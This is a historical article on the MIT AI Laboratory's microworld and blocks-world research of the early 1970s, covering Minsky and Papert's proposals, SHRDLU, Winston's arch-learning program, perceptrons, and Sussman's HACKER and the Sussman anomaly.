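# The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's microworlds and blocks world research

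## What a microworld was and why the laboratory worked with toy blocks

In the artificial intelligence research of the early 1970s, a microworld was a small, simplified domain that researchers treated as complete in itself, although most statements about it would be false in the real world. The best known was the blocks world, a table of toy bricks, wedges and pyramids that a program could describe, stack and move, either through a camera and a mechanical arm or only in simulation. The domain was small enough that a programmer could supply all the knowledge a program needed and then study how the program used it.

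The approach belongs mainly to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its two directors, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Their group dated from 1958 and was for some years part of Project MAC, MIT's large programme of research on shared computers. It became a separate laboratory in December 1970, according to *Project MAC Progress Report VIII* (Licklider and Fredkin, 1971). Most of its money came from ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency of the US Department of Defense. The National Science Foundation paid for work on education and child development, which the directors regarded as part of the same inquiry. Minsky and Papert (1971) wrote in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* that ideas about programming machines kept turning into ideas about teaching children, and vice versa.

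### Power and knowledge

The case for microworlds began with a criticism of the rest of the field. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request the laboratory numbered AI Memo 185, Minsky and Papert (1970) wrote that existing techniques did well by human standards on "toy" problems, meaning puzzles, games and other situations that have little to do with the rest of reality. On tasks that required some understanding of space, time, economics or people's desires, they wrote, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". Minsky and Papert (1971) restated the case with some changes in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, which is dated 11 December 1971 and which the laboratory issued in January 1972 as AI Memo 252.

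Minsky and Papert's main target was automatic theorem proving. A theorem prover tries to prove or disprove a statement from a set of others, such as the axioms of group theory or a list of facts about pencils, desks and houses. Many provers of the time relied on a single rule of inference called resolution, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C". To prove a statement, the program adds its negation to the set and keeps combining statements until it reaches a contradiction. Resolution was attractive because it works on any subject, but each derived statement can be combined with others, so the possible steps multiply as the set grows. Minsky and Papert observed that such programs did a presentable job on a small body of knowledge, but that with a larger one, the typical program "grinds to an exponential stop of one sort or another".

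Minsky and Papert saw two ways to respond. The POWER strategy is to seek more computing power in general, through parallel machines, better resolution methods or faster searches, which is supposed to help whatever facts the database contains. The KNOWLEDGE strategy is to find better ways to express, recognise and use particular kinds of knowledge. On this view, a good scientist owes most of her advantage to a well-organised store of facts, models, analogies and planning habits, and her general powers of reasoning may differ little from a child's. Minsky and Papert called the contrast a caricature and admitted that nobody held either position in its pure form. They thought an intelligent person must also have learned procedures for organising new knowledge, so that learning speeds up further learning.

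Their example was a mathematician who needs the volume of an odd shape. He will try cutting it into familiar pieces, or enclosing it tightly in a familiar shape and subtracting the excess. The finished proof doesn't include these methods, though he might not have found it without them. A theorem prover could store the facts that appear in a proof, but it had no convenient place for the knowledge a person needs to find the proof or put it to other uses.

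The directors, Minsky and Papert, acted on this. They told ARPA in the 1970 proposal that they were not encouraging their students to pursue formal deductive methods, such as more efficient resolution provers, in experimental work. They suspected that theorem proving was drawing effort away from the study of intelligence, as they believed perceptrons (simple learning networks) had done in the 1960s.

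In October 1971 Minsky and Papert added a more specific argument. If the car is near the garage and the garage is near the house, then the car is near the house. But if that inference becomes an unrestricted rule, a program can prove that 1 is near 100 by going through 1.001, 1.002 and so on. The obvious remedy is a second rule that forbids using the first more than about four times without some reason to think the scale is still the same. This second rule is about the process of deduction, and Minsky and Papert held that no ordinary system of logic could express it. A programmer could express it in PLANNER, a language by their student Carl Hewitt that allows advice to be attached to a goal, such as what to try first and what to try if that fails.

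This is a good argument for giving a program advice about its own deductions but a weaker one against logic, since a designer could keep the facts in logical form and put the advice in a separate layer that controls the prover. The directors also had no proof that resolution must fail. They conceded in 1970 that there was "no nontrivial solid knowledge" about the relative power or the limits of deductive procedures, and they hoped for theorems that would supply some. They steered students elsewhere based on what they had seen theorem provers do.

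### The engineer's fairy tale

They explained what they wanted instead through a story about an engineer who has to analyse a physical system. The engineer starts by imagining an unrealistically simple version in which every part is perfectly rigid, there is no friction, and the forces obey Hooke's law, so that a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch. The equations are easy to solve, but they give the absurd result that the system offers infinite resistance to disturbance at one particular frequency.

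Minsky and Papert gave no equations, but a weight on a spring will serve. Suppose that a hand shakes the top of a spring of stiffness k up and down, by a distance X and at angular frequency ω, while a weight of mass m hangs from the bottom. Without friction, the varying force that the hand must supply has the size

F = k m ω² X / |k − m ω²|

At ω = √(k/m) the denominator is zero, so the formula gives an infinite force. In a real spring, friction adds a term to the denominator that isn't zero at this frequency, so the force is finite, though large if the friction is slight.

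The engineer recognises the absurd answer as the mark of a resonance, so the real system must do something interesting near that frequency. He builds a second model with damping and coupling terms and studies it only in that neighbourhood. The second model is probably bad elsewhere too, because it still assumes rigid parts, but he has reason to believe that those errors are harmless in the band he cares about. He finds two finite resonances, close together and opposite in phase, which account for the infinity in the first model. He may then build a third model for nonlinear effects. In the progress report, Minsky and Papert named the models as if they were subroutines. Plan ULTRASIMPLE produces the absurd answer, and because the engineer knows how ULTRASIMPLE behaves, he knows to call plan LINEAR next.

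Each of these models is a "micro-world" in their sense. It describes a fairyland, simplified so heavily that nearly everything one could say of it would be "literally false" of real objects. They defended these models by arguing that people depend on such models all the time, in everyday thinking as much as in engineering. The engineer's first model gave him the wrong force but still showed him where to look. They had written in 1970 that, for hunches and approximations, the distinction between true and false matters less than the one between fruitful and sterile. They thought the central problem of the field was how a larger system could use these models' predictions without "being misled by their incompatibility with literal truth".

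Unlike a program confined to one microworld, the engineer knows which of his models' assumptions are false, what sort of error each one causes and which model to try next. Much of the intelligence in the example lies in that knowledge. A program with only ULTRASIMPLE would return infinite resistance and stop. The example therefore supports using microworlds as parts of a larger system, but gives much less support to a microworld on its own.

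### Why blocks, and what was to follow

Minsky and Papert wanted to build collections of knowledge for several microworlds and "ultimately to learn how to knit them together". Researchers had already learned how to organise deep but narrow knowledge from special-purpose programs such as DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules, and MACSYMA, which did algebra and calculus. The next systems would be broader and shallower. Each would be a small but complete problem solver for some simplified situation, written so that both programmers and other programs could read it. A more sophisticated system could then use the small one's naive solution as a plan, and a learning program could start from the small system and try to improve it.

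Blocks suited this plan partly because the laboratory was already trying to make a computer see and handle them. Plain, flat-sided solids under good light have fewer shadows, reflections and textures than a real desk top, but they still raise questions about geometry, support, planning and language. In the late 1960s the group was proud when its machine saw a single well-lit cube well enough to add it to a tower. By 1970 the machine could look at a set of blocks that partly hid one another, take the structure apart and rebuild it in mirror image. Patrick Winston's program that learned what an arch is and Gerald Sussman's HACKER, a program that wrote and debugged its own procedures, also used the blocks world.

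People often asked why the laboratory worked on such specific problems when its ambitions were so general. The directors replied that a young science does best by understanding a few particular problems thoroughly, and otherwise risks "fruitless periods of speculations and generalities".

Minsky and Papert also drew their main idea about combining different kinds of knowledge from vision. Earlier programs recorded the light, sharpened the contours, found the edges, grouped the edges into objects and named the objects, always in that order. A mistake at one stage carried through to all the later ones. Minsky and Papert proposed replacing this fixed order with heterarchy, in which a program's modules call on one another as needed. They took the word from Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of the theory of neural networks. They compared the modules to specialists in a large organisation who consult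 each other and send a problem back for further study, whereas in the older scheme each specialist did his part, passed it on and forgot it.

A. K. Griffith's line finder, which Minsky and Papert described to ARPA, was an early, partial case of heterarchy. Its first pass often missed real lines but seldom proposed false ones. A second step checked whether the lines enclosed reasonable shapes and listed the places where a line was probably missing. The program then applied slower, better tests only at those places. Minsky and Papert reported much greater reliability for the same computing effort, but gave no figures. Full heterarchy was harder to achieve. In October 1971 they conceded that their new vision system still worked "as if it were a series of separate heterarchical programs".

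### Children's stories and a million statements

Blocks have no motives, so to study motives the laboratory turned to stories for young children, which graduate student Eugene Charniak was researching. The aim was to find out what makes up common-sense knowledge, the everyday understanding of objects, people, causes and purposes that a young child uses without effort.

In one fable, a fox asks a vain crow to sing, and the crow drops its meat. Minsky and Papert pointed out that neither rewriting the story in baby syntax (crow on tree, crow has meat) nor using more powerful logic makes it easier for a machine to tell whether the fox thinks the crow has a lovely voice. The machine lacks a small theory of flattery that covers when to expect it, what forms it takes, and what it leads to. Such a theory is very hard to state to a machine that has no notion that people speak for reasons other than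 conveying facts.

In another story, Janet tells Bill that his ball is not very good and offers to trade her lollipop for it. A program that takes this literally will conclude that the ball is bad. Attaching a probability to her statement only postpones the question of what she means. Recording that Janet *thinks* the ball is bad comes closer but is, in their phrase, "still dead wrong", because she is trying to make Bill value the ball less so that he will trade. The program needs a model of bargaining. Since Bill seems to see through the ploy, the program's model of Bill must also contain a simplified copy of that bargaining model.

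By October 1971 Charniak had a working program that dealt with a similar case. Jack has a box of paints, Janet has been given only pencils, and she tells him that the paints make his airplane look funny. Asked why Janet said the paints were bad, the program answered that she wanted them. The program took the story in a special format rather than in English, and the directors, who gave this example, did not say how well it handled other stories.

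To understand even a few lines about Janet, a machine would need to know about time, ownership, persuasion and pretending, and have some way to compare the value of food with the value of toys. In 1970 Minsky and Papert granted that the list of such requirements looks endless at first, but maintained that it is only large. They were convinced that "less than a million statements", or the equivalent, could orient a powerful intelligence well to the real world. They gave no calculation for the figure, but expected new concepts to become harder to find and less essential as the catalogue grew. Assembling it would take many man-years, like an encyclopedia. They thought it unreasonable to begin before there were convincing prototypes, and microworlds were a way to look for them.

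Minsky and Papert sounded more careful in the progress report. They wrote that the common-sense knowledge behind getting to the airport or changing a tire could fill a small book, and that each new problem area would fill another. Eventually a new problem might need only a few extra facts, but they thought it unreasonable to expect that before a system had the breadth of a child in elementary school.

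### SHRDLU

Their working example of a microworld was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's thesis project. Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* described a system that answers questions, carries out commands and accepts information in ordinary English. Its world was a simulated table on a display screen, with a box, some blocks and pyramids, and a single hand. A user could tell SHRDLU to stack blocks, ask what the box contained or why it had cleared off a cube, and define a new word such as "steeple", after which SHRDLU could build one.

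The full text of the progress report, in Licklider and Fredkin, describes how SHRDLU worked. The program stored the scene as a list of assertions, such as that one block supports another, and updated the list after every move. To grasp a block with something on top, it created a subgoal of clearing the top, which required finding an empty space for whatever was there. It used the same machinery for language, turning a phrase such as "a red cube" into a small PLANNER procedure that could search the scene for a matching object. The parser could use the result while still working on the sentence.

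Grammar allows two readings of the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box." Either the pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. The scene contained no blue pyramid on a block, so SHRDLU carried out the second reading.

The directors asked their readers to treat the sample dialogue with some scepticism. The program had a very small vocabulary, and the conversation worked because the human operator stayed within it. That one demonstration used most of the 1970 version's vocabulary, and the program could not have handled a discussion of how the faces and edges of its blocks relate. Winograd later came to doubt how far such programs could be extended.

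Some of the simplifications were hard to remove. Objects never rotated, and each was supported only by whatever lay directly below its centre of gravity. SHRDLU therefore could not handle a bridge or an arch, in which one object rests on several. In October 1971 Minsky and Papert judged that small additions would not easily fix this, because every procedure for building things assumed a single support. They preferred the idea of leaving the blocks world intact and connecting it to a second microworld, about what towers and boxes are for. The second would determine which structure to build, and the blocks world would determine how to build it. "Even this has not yet been done," they wrote. The laboratory nevertheless kept its approach, and in *Proposal to Arpa for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* it told its sponsor that the general position of 1970 and 1971 still held.

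## Patrick Winston's program that learned what an arch is

SHRDLU could learn a new word such as "steeple" if its user defined the word in English. Patrick Winston wanted a program that could work out a definition from examples, and he described one in his doctoral thesis under Minsky, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). A teacher showed the program block structures one at a time and told it which were arches. After four structures, it had a workable description of an arch.

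### From a line drawing to a description

The program took a line drawing of some blocks as input and first divided it into separate objects, using a method derived from SEE, a program Adolfo Guzman had written by 1968. SEE worked out which regions of a drawing (the areas enclosed by lines) were faces of the same body, but it did not recognise shapes.

The evidence came from the vertices, where lines meet. As Minsky and Papert explained, each type of vertex suggests something about the regions around it. In a FORK, three lines spread out from a point, usually because three faces of one object meet there, so SEE linked all three regions. An ARROW, which looks like an arrowhead with a shaft, usually marks an outer corner where two faces share an edge, so SEE linked the regions on either side of the shaft. In a drawing of a single brick, the FORK at the near corner is enough to link the three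 visible faces.

These rules sometimes create false links, for example when a FORK comes from a concave corner. Guzman corrected for this partly by using the TEE, where one line stops against another. A TEE usually means that the edge of one object has passed behind another object, so certain arrangements with a TEE cancelled a link that another vertex would have created. He also deleted a link if it was the only one between two groups of regions that were each tightly linked internally. SEE could sort the thirteen regions of one picture into four blocks, three forming a bridge and the fourth lying across it.

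It still merged some objects that a person would separate. It could not offer a second suggestion if another program rejected its first, and it used no knowledge of which shapes are common. Minsky and Papert thought getting so far without such knowledge was a virtue but "a fault to insist on this". David Waltz's line labelling later gave this kind of analysis a more systematic basis.

Once it had the bodies, Winston's program looked for relations among them and built a network called a structural description. The nodes stand for objects, and the labelled links stand for relations such as "supported by". The links record only relative position, so two arches that look quite different can have the same network.

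Winston's learning program started from a line drawing that someone had to supply, because it did not find the lines in a camera picture itself. His 1972 paper *The MIT Robot* described a larger system that used a camera to view a block structure and built a copy of it from spare blocks. That system took up about 100,000 words of computer memory and had more than a dozen authors. Finding the lines in the camera's picture had taken more effort than all the other work in the paper.

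### The four scenes

*The MIT Robot* presents the arch lesson in four steps. The teacher first shows an ordinary arch, a brick lying across two upright bricks, and names it. The program stores the whole network under "arch". It cannot yet determine which parts of the network matter.

The second scene has the same three bricks, but the top one is on the table. The teacher says this is not an arch. It is a near miss, an example that is not an instance of a concept because of one or a few differences. The program compares the new network with the stored one, finds that the support links are missing, and changes those links in its description of an arch from SUPPORTED-BY to MUST-BE-SUPPORTED-BY.

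The third scene is another near miss: the top brick is back in place, but the two supports touch. The new network has a contact link that the stored description lacks, so the program adds MUST-NOT-TOUCH between the supports.

The fourth scene is a genuine arch with a wedge on top in place of the brick. Now the description has to become looser. The program could have invented a class called "brick or wedge", but Winston had it search its stored hierarchy for the smallest class that contains both shapes. That class is "prism". The description changed as follows:

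| Part of the description | After the first arch | After the top block on the table | After the touching supports | After the wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the top block | Brick | Brick | Brick | Prism |
| Links from the top block to the supports | SUPPORTED-BY | MUST-BE-SUPPORTED-BY | MUST-BE-SUPPORTED-BY | MUST-BE-SUPPORTED-BY |
| Contact between the supports | No link | No link | MUST-NOT-TOUCH | MUST-NOT-TOUCH |

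The program's description of an arch is now a prism that rests on two upright blocks that don't touch. Minsky and Papert showed the example with touching supports before the one with a missing support, and their version of the lesson ends with the same description.

The near misses make such a short lesson possible. If an arch and a non-arch differ in exactly one respect, that respect must matter, because otherwise the second structure would be an arch too. Positive examples can't establish this, because even if a teacher showed a hundred arches with a gap between the supports, the gap might still be a coincidence.

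### Several differences, and new scenes

To compare two networks, the program first matches the nodes that probably correspond. It then builds a third network with a node for each matched pair and attaches notes describing any differences, such as that one object is a brick and the other a wedge. This third network has the same format as a scene description, so the program can compare two sets of differences the same way it compares two scenes. Winston used this for analogy puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these?" The program described the changes from A to B and from C to each candidate answer, then chose the candidate whose change was most like the first.

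A near miss often differs from the stored description in more than one way, so the program ranks the differences to decide which one explains the teacher's "no". Minsky and Papert thought that in a world of building blocks, support and contact should rank above colour, exact shape or relations such as "in front of". The program acts on the highest-ranked difference but keeps the alternatives, and goes back to them if a later example shows the choice was wrong.

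Suppose a non-arch has both a wedge on top and supports that touch. If the program picks the wedge as the reason the example is not an arch, it will require the top to be a brick. A real arch with a wedge on top then contradicts that requirement, so the program returns to the earlier choice and forbids contact between the supports instead.

To identify a new scene, the program looks for the description in memory that most closely matches the scene's network. Compulsory links can rule out a match that would otherwise be close. Before the lesson on contact, the program tentatively identified the structure with touching supports as an arch, because it was more similar to the arch the program had just stored than to its tables and towers. After the lesson, the program could no longer identify the structure as an arch. The program could also use a learned concept to describe other scenes. Its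 description of one scene of nine blocks was a tangle of relations that Minsky and Papert called almost useless, until it learned "arch" and could describe the scene in terms of arches.

### From three blocks to any number

Winston also taught the program what a column is, which required a way to treat several blocks as a group. His grouping procedure starts with a broad candidate group and then narrows it. In one example, six blocks stand on a table. The procedure lists the properties that more than half of them share and drops two blocks, mainly because of their shape. It then makes a new list for the remaining four, finds that most are medium-sized, and drops another block mainly because its size differs, leaving three. For a stack, the procedure follows the chain of support links, and the network records a "typical member" and the number of members.

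The column lesson had six scenes:

1. A stack of three bricks is a column.
2. A stack with its edges out of line is not, so alignment becomes compulsory.
3. A neat stack with wedges in it is a column, so the typical member becomes a prism.
4. A structure without the support links is not a column, so support becomes compulsory.
5. A structure with only two blocks is not a column. The grouping procedure doesn't count a pair as a group, so being a group becomes compulsory.
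6. A stack of four is a column. The smallest class in memory that contains both "three" and "four" is "integer", so the number of members becomes any integer.

The last step depended on what the hierarchy happened to contain, so it was less remarkable as induction than it can look. Minsky and Papert pointed out that the program could have used a class called "small integer" if the hierarchy had included one. They wrote that whether the conclusion was too rash for so few examples depended on too many other things for the question to make much sense. They also suggested attaching a warning to conclusions that rest on weak evidence. "Any integer" was also broader than what the program accepted in practice, since a two-block stack would still fail the requirement to be a group.

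### How much of this was learning?

The program had the relations "supported by" and "touch" before it saw an arch, and "aligned" before it saw a column. During the lessons, it selected among these relations and did not create new ones. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that such programs were not "self-organizing systems" and had many built-in "innate ideas", and they were unsure how much initial structure an intelligent learner would need.

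The class hierarchy shaped the learned concept as much as the relations did, so the examples alone did not determine it. Because the program had the class "prism" in memory, one example with a wedge on top was enough for it to accept any prism there. If the only class above "brick" had been "object", the same four scenes would have produced an arch with anything on top. An example with a pyramid on top would also have made the program generalize to "object", even with "prism" available, because a pyramid is not a prism.

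The teacher had to know what an arch is, guess what the program's current description lacked and build a scene to correct it. Some later research gives an idea of how much work this saved the program. By 1981 there were several methods for the same general task, and *Inductive Learning of Structural Descriptions* (Dietterich and Michalski, 1981) reviewed a selection of them against explicit criteria. *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* (VanLehn, 1989) described concept learning in Sierra, a program that learned procedures, and likened it to Winston's "famous arch learner".

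When a negative example matched Sierra's current concept, the program had to find which extra conditions would exclude it while leaving the concept as general as possible. It could choose any combination from a pool of 30 to 150 conditions. An early version often took 30 hours or more to process a few negative examples. A better algorithm cut this to a minute or two, but VanLehn noted that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that stays fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

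A good near miss removes most of this search, because a negative example that differs in a single condition leaves the learner only one condition to add. Sierra tracked all the concepts that fitted the examples so far, which was more demanding than working with one description and backing up when it failed, as Winston's program did. Even so, the arch lesson looks efficient partly because the teacher has already done some of the computation.

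Winston replied that dependence on a teacher was a feature of the program. He was partly right, since people learn a great deal from teachers, and the ability to learn from well-chosen examples is useful. But the program showed that a learner with the right vocabulary can quickly acquire a concept from someone who already has it, which is a narrower result than discovering concepts in unsorted experience.

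Minsky and Papert tried to show that a child could learn without the teacher. In their example, a boy playing with a toy car wants an obstacle that takes two hands to get through. The ordinary arch is good, an arch with touching supports is impossible to get through, one without a raised top is too easy, and one with a wedge is good again. He therefore reaches the same four verdicts as the teacher. They conceded that he would need to generate plausible structures, work out why one was unsatisfactory and rebuild an earlier version after a collapse, and that he was unlikely to succeed in four tries. If the scenes came in a bad order, the program or the child could go "irreparably off the track".

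### What an arch is for

The toy car also shows that the final description leaves out why people care about the gap between the supports, which is that it forms a passage. The program can require the gap, but it has no concept of a passage.

Michael Freiling, also at the laboratory, took up this problem in *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures* (1973). He proposed to extend Winston's program with descriptions of what objects are for, and to organise its separate models into a hierarchy. "An arch is principally something we can pass through," he wrote. He argued that a purely structural description can't easily capture a class such as things that will support a television set, because tables and shelves have little structure in common.

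Freiling represented a hole as a block of air. An arch then has a block of air with solid material on three sides, and its function is to let an object of suitable size pass through. He drew a structure in which Winston's method could be expected to find 15 different arches, since any arrangement of blocks may serve as a support. A search by function would find only one, because the structure had one hole. If a loose block filled the hole, the program could still treat that space as a hole, because the block would move independently of the rest.

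Describing objects by function also caused problems. Freiling used the term "port" for a hole with four sides. In a scene with two small arches holding up a third, the search missed the simple arch on top because it had no floor and so did not count as a port. A table and a pedestal had nearly the same functional description, but Freiling saw an advantage in this, since a program that needed a pedestal could use a table. He wanted to keep separate descriptions of structure and function and use both.

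These were proposals for a program he had in mind, and he called most or all of them tentative. He also assumed a complete view of every structure and full information about which blocks were attached. His proposals therefore added knowledge to the microworld but removed the problem of seeing it. He left open whether the simple link he had found between form and function was an artefact of the blocks world.

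### Descriptions against numbers

Minsky and Papert contrasted Winston's program with a tradition of programs that learn by adjusting numbers, including Arthur Samuel's checkers program and perceptrons. A perceptron computes many simple functions of a picture, multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It learns by changing the weights after each example.

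Minsky and Papert had studied the limits of perceptrons in their book *Perceptrons*. A perceptron might learn to recognise squares, or to recognise circles, but the same machine would probably not learn the class "circles or squares". It could not describe "a circle inside a square".

They also objected that the importance of one weight depends on all the others, so after the learning is over a single weight has no meaning that another part of the system could use. They called this "terminal learning", useful at the last stage of a task but something that could cripple a system that has to go on developing. A chess program of the time had a similar defect. When it found that a knight could move to a certain square and attack both queen and rook, it returned only a numerical score for the position. With a description of the fork, it could have looked for moves that guard the square or get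 one of the pieces away. MUST-NOT-TOUCH is a description of this kind, and they thought it would not be hard to turn the learned description of an arch into a procedure for building one.

Minsky and Papert doubted that practice works by gradual strengthening. They thought slow improvement was mostly a series of distinct changes to a procedure, each too small for an observer to notice. As an illustration, they wrote that a child takes perhaps fifteen minutes to learn to walk on stilts, but only five if someone says to keep pulling the stilts up. They cited no experiment for these figures.

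The obvious way to make perceptrons more powerful was to stack them in layers. A convergence theorem guarantees that the learning procedure for a single layer will find suitable weights if they exist. Minsky and Papert observed that nobody had found an equally attractive theorem for several layers. They suspected that the difficulty was fundamental and that "there simply do not exist algorithms for finding solutions in such spaces" that work by successive local approximations, but said they could not prove this or even state it in proper technical terms.

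The suspicion was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called back-propagation could train networks with several layers. The method starts from the error E in the network's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how E would change if each weight w changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

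w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of each step in a successive local approximation. The method needs units whose output varies smoothly, because a hard threshold does not show which way to move. Back-propagation had no general guarantee of finding the best weights, so Minsky and Papert were right that the single-layer theorem would not carry over easily. The method worked in practice without one, and today's image recognisers and large language models learn by versions of it.

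Minsky and Papert had also doubted that a second layer would add much even if someone could train it. They considered a machine in which threshold units feed another threshold unit, and believed that it could do little more than a perceptron of low order, meaning one whose simple functions each look at only a few input points. A standard counterexample is deciding whether an odd number of n inputs are on. *Perceptrons* itself proves that an ordinary perceptron needs a function that looks at all n inputs at once. The two-layer machine needs only n simple units. Let unit k have the output hₖ = 1 when at least k inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. Then the sum

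h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … ± hₙ

is 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even, so a final threshold of one half gives the answer.

The claim that numerical learning must be terminal also turned out to be wrong. Engineers now routinely take a network that has learned one task and train it further on another, and the features in its early layers often remain useful. Such networks also learn to find edges and objects in camera images, which had taken the builders of the copying robot the most effort. The complaint that a single weight has no separate meaning has held up better. Researchers still have to work hard to find out what a trained network has learned, whereas Winston could read his program's description of an arch directly from its links.

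## Gerald Sussman's HACKER, a program that wrote and debugged its own procedures

Gerald Sussman's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973), presented HACKER, a problem solver for the blocks world "whose performance improves with practice". Winston's program could recognise an arch but not build one. Sussman, who was working with Papert, wanted a program that could acquire procedures and, above all, get better at them. An earlier memo, *Teaching of Procedures* (Sussman, 1972), explains much of the reasoning behind HACKER.

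Sussman relied on introspection about his own programming. He wrote that a programmer hardly ever starts with nothing. Usually he has a program that almost does the job, works out why it falls short and patches it. Sussman concluded that writing a program can generally be treated as debugging an existing one. A skill grows in the same way. The learner writes a rough procedure, watches it fail, works out what kind of bug caused the failure and repairs it. Levitin (1985), in *Toward a Richer Language for Describing Software Errors*, calls the idea "problem solving by debugging almost-right plans".

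HACKER kept its facts about blocks, such as what it means for a block to have a clear top, separate from its knowledge of programming. That knowledge consisted of general coding tricks, such as how to write a loop that deals with every object of some kind. Sussman hoped that perhaps 50 tricks would cover almost all programming knowledge, so that moving HACKER to a new subject would mean replacing only the facts. The laboratory's *Proposal to Arpa for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* gave a reason to expect some transfer, which was that rearranging blocks to make room for another is much like moving data in a computer's memory to make room for more.

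### From a problem to a stored procedure

HACKER first searched its Answer Library, a collection of procedures indexed by the types of problem they solved. If one was suitable, HACKER ran it. Otherwise, it wrote a new one using its facts about blocks and its coding tricks.

Before running a new procedure, HACKER checked it with its critics, which were rules for spotting bugs it had encountered before. It then ran the procedure, monitoring it closely for illegal moves and for steps that undid what an earlier step had achieved. When the procedure failed, HACKER classified the bug, patched the code and, where it could, summarised the bug as a new critic. It could also generalise a successful procedure, for instance by replacing the names of particular blocks with variables, and add it to the library.

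To diagnose bugs, HACKER needed a record of each piece of code's purpose, so it attached machine-readable comments to the code it wrote. One kind of comment listed the conditions a step needed, and another recorded that a group of steps was meant to set up a later one. An ordinary program could report a failed move, but HACKER could trace it back to the subgoal that had called for it.

### Clearing a block

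The memo describes the simplest kind of failure. A hand can lift only one block at a time, and that block must have nothing on top of it. HACKER starts with a built-in operation, PUTON, and one short procedure that uses PUTON to place one block on another. A comment on the procedure lists two prerequisites, a clear top on the block to be moved and enough space at its destination, but the procedure has no code to achieve them.

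If the goal is to put A on B while C is on A, PUTON fails and returns the error "unsatisfied prerequisite", along with the fact that C is on A. HACKER finds the comment about prerequisites, confirms that one is false and patches the procedure with steps that achieve both prerequisites before calling PUTON.

The first new step is to clear A, and HACKER has no procedure for this. It does have a definition, which is that a block has a clear top if no block is on it. A coding trick turns this definition into a loop that gets each block off A. A fact about blocks supplies a way to do that by putting the block on something else. Another trick supplies code to choose a destination. HACKER chooses the table and moves C there with the block-placing procedure it has just patched. Then it puts A on B.

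Only one block was in the way, but the new procedure can clear a whole pile. If another block is on top of C, the attempt to move C calls the clearing procedure again for C. Sussman pointed out that HACKER had obtained a completely general routine from one specific problem. The generality came from the definition and coding tricks he had supplied, which HACKER applied in response to the failure, much as Winston's class hierarchy supplied "prism".

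Some prerequisites are less clearly defined. If B has no room for A, B may be cluttered with blocks that don't need to be there, or the blocks on B may be badly arranged. HACKER had a strategy for each case, but neither was guaranteed to work. It tried removing the clutter first, and stopped as soon as there was enough room.

In one of Sussman's examples, the goal is to put A and B side by side on C. PUTON normally places a block in the middle, for stability, so A leaves no room for B. HACKER cannot clear A away, because the goal requires A to be on C, so it pushes A to the edge and puts B beside it. HACKER has now moved A twice in a row, which it treats as a sign that it should have put A in the right place to begin with. Although the procedure succeeded, HACKER debugs it afterward so that A goes to the edge the first time. Sussman was concerned with more than efficiency, because if other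 blocks had to sit on A and B, pushing them aside later would mean pushing whole towers.

### Achieving subgoals one at a time

When a goal had several parts, HACKER at first assumed that it could achieve them independently, one after another. This linear assumption, as it is often called, made a first draft easy to write because HACKER could write code for each subgoal without considering the others. For many problems, the draft was correct.

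HACKER detected its mistakes by protecting each subgoal it achieved until the whole goal was complete. Any step that would undo a protected subgoal caused an error. The 1973 proposal gives an example of why a program needs this. A program has to put a blue block on a green block that has a pyramid on it. It clears the green block by moving the pyramid onto the blue block, but then it can't move the blue block. A programmer could add a rule against putting things on a block that is about to move. Sussman's rule was about programs rather than blocks, and was to protect the known prerequisites of a goal before working on its subgoals.

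Given three blocks on the table and the goal of a tower with A on B and B on C, HACKER's draft puts A on B, protects that result and then tries to put B on C. The hand can't lift B until it is clear, and clearing it requires taking A off, which violates the protection.

HACKER classifies this bug as PREREQUISITE-CLOBBERS-BROTHER-GOAL. The subgoals are "brothers" because they belong to the same larger goal, and a prerequisite of the second, clearing the top of B, "clobbers" (undoes) the first. According to the memo, HACKER works back from the error to find a choice it could have made differently. Finding another place for A would not help, because A would still have to leave B. Making space on C first would not help either, although a program written in PLANNER would have tried it and failed. HACKER can therefore only change the order of the subgoals.

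The patch swaps the two steps, so the procedure puts B on C and then A on B. Because HACKER wrote the procedure for any three blocks, it never has to repair the procedure for a different three. The new critic also catches the same mistake in other drafts before they run. Levitin noted that HACKER still had to run into each type of error once before it had a critic for it.

In October 1972 HACKER could write and patch some elementary programs, but it could not yet do everything the memo described. Sussman said that the debugging knowledge behind the tower example was "not yet coded". The thesis followed in August 1973.

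### The Sussman anomaly

The patch fails on a slightly different tower problem, in which C starts on top of A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is still A on B and B on C. This problem, known as the Sussman anomaly, is usually credited to Allen Brown, another researcher at the laboratory, but it took Sussman's name because he discussed it in his thesis.

If the program first tries to put A on B, it moves C to the table and A onto B. It must then take A off again to move B. If it first tries to put B on C, it can do so in one move, because both blocks are clear. But C is still on A, so the three blocks now form a tower with B at the top and A at the bottom. To free A, the program must take B off C, which undoes the subgoal it has just achieved.

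A program that simply redoes whatever it has undone will get there in the end:

| Move | Starting with A on B | Starting with B on C | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to the table | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
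| 7 | | A onto B | |

The shortest plan mixes the steps for the two subgoals. Dyer points out in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that its first and last steps belong to the plan for putting A on B, and the steps between them to the plan for putting B on C. A program that finishes one subgoal before starting the other cannot produce this plan, whichever subgoal it chooses first.

When achieving one subgoal undid another, HACKER reversed their order, but in this problem the reversed order fails too. It could reach the goal only by letting one subgoal be undone and then achieving it again, which made its plan longer than necessary. Nau (1993) saw this as the main reason the problem interested researchers. They wanted a *good* plan, though they seldom said so explicitly in the planning literature until later.

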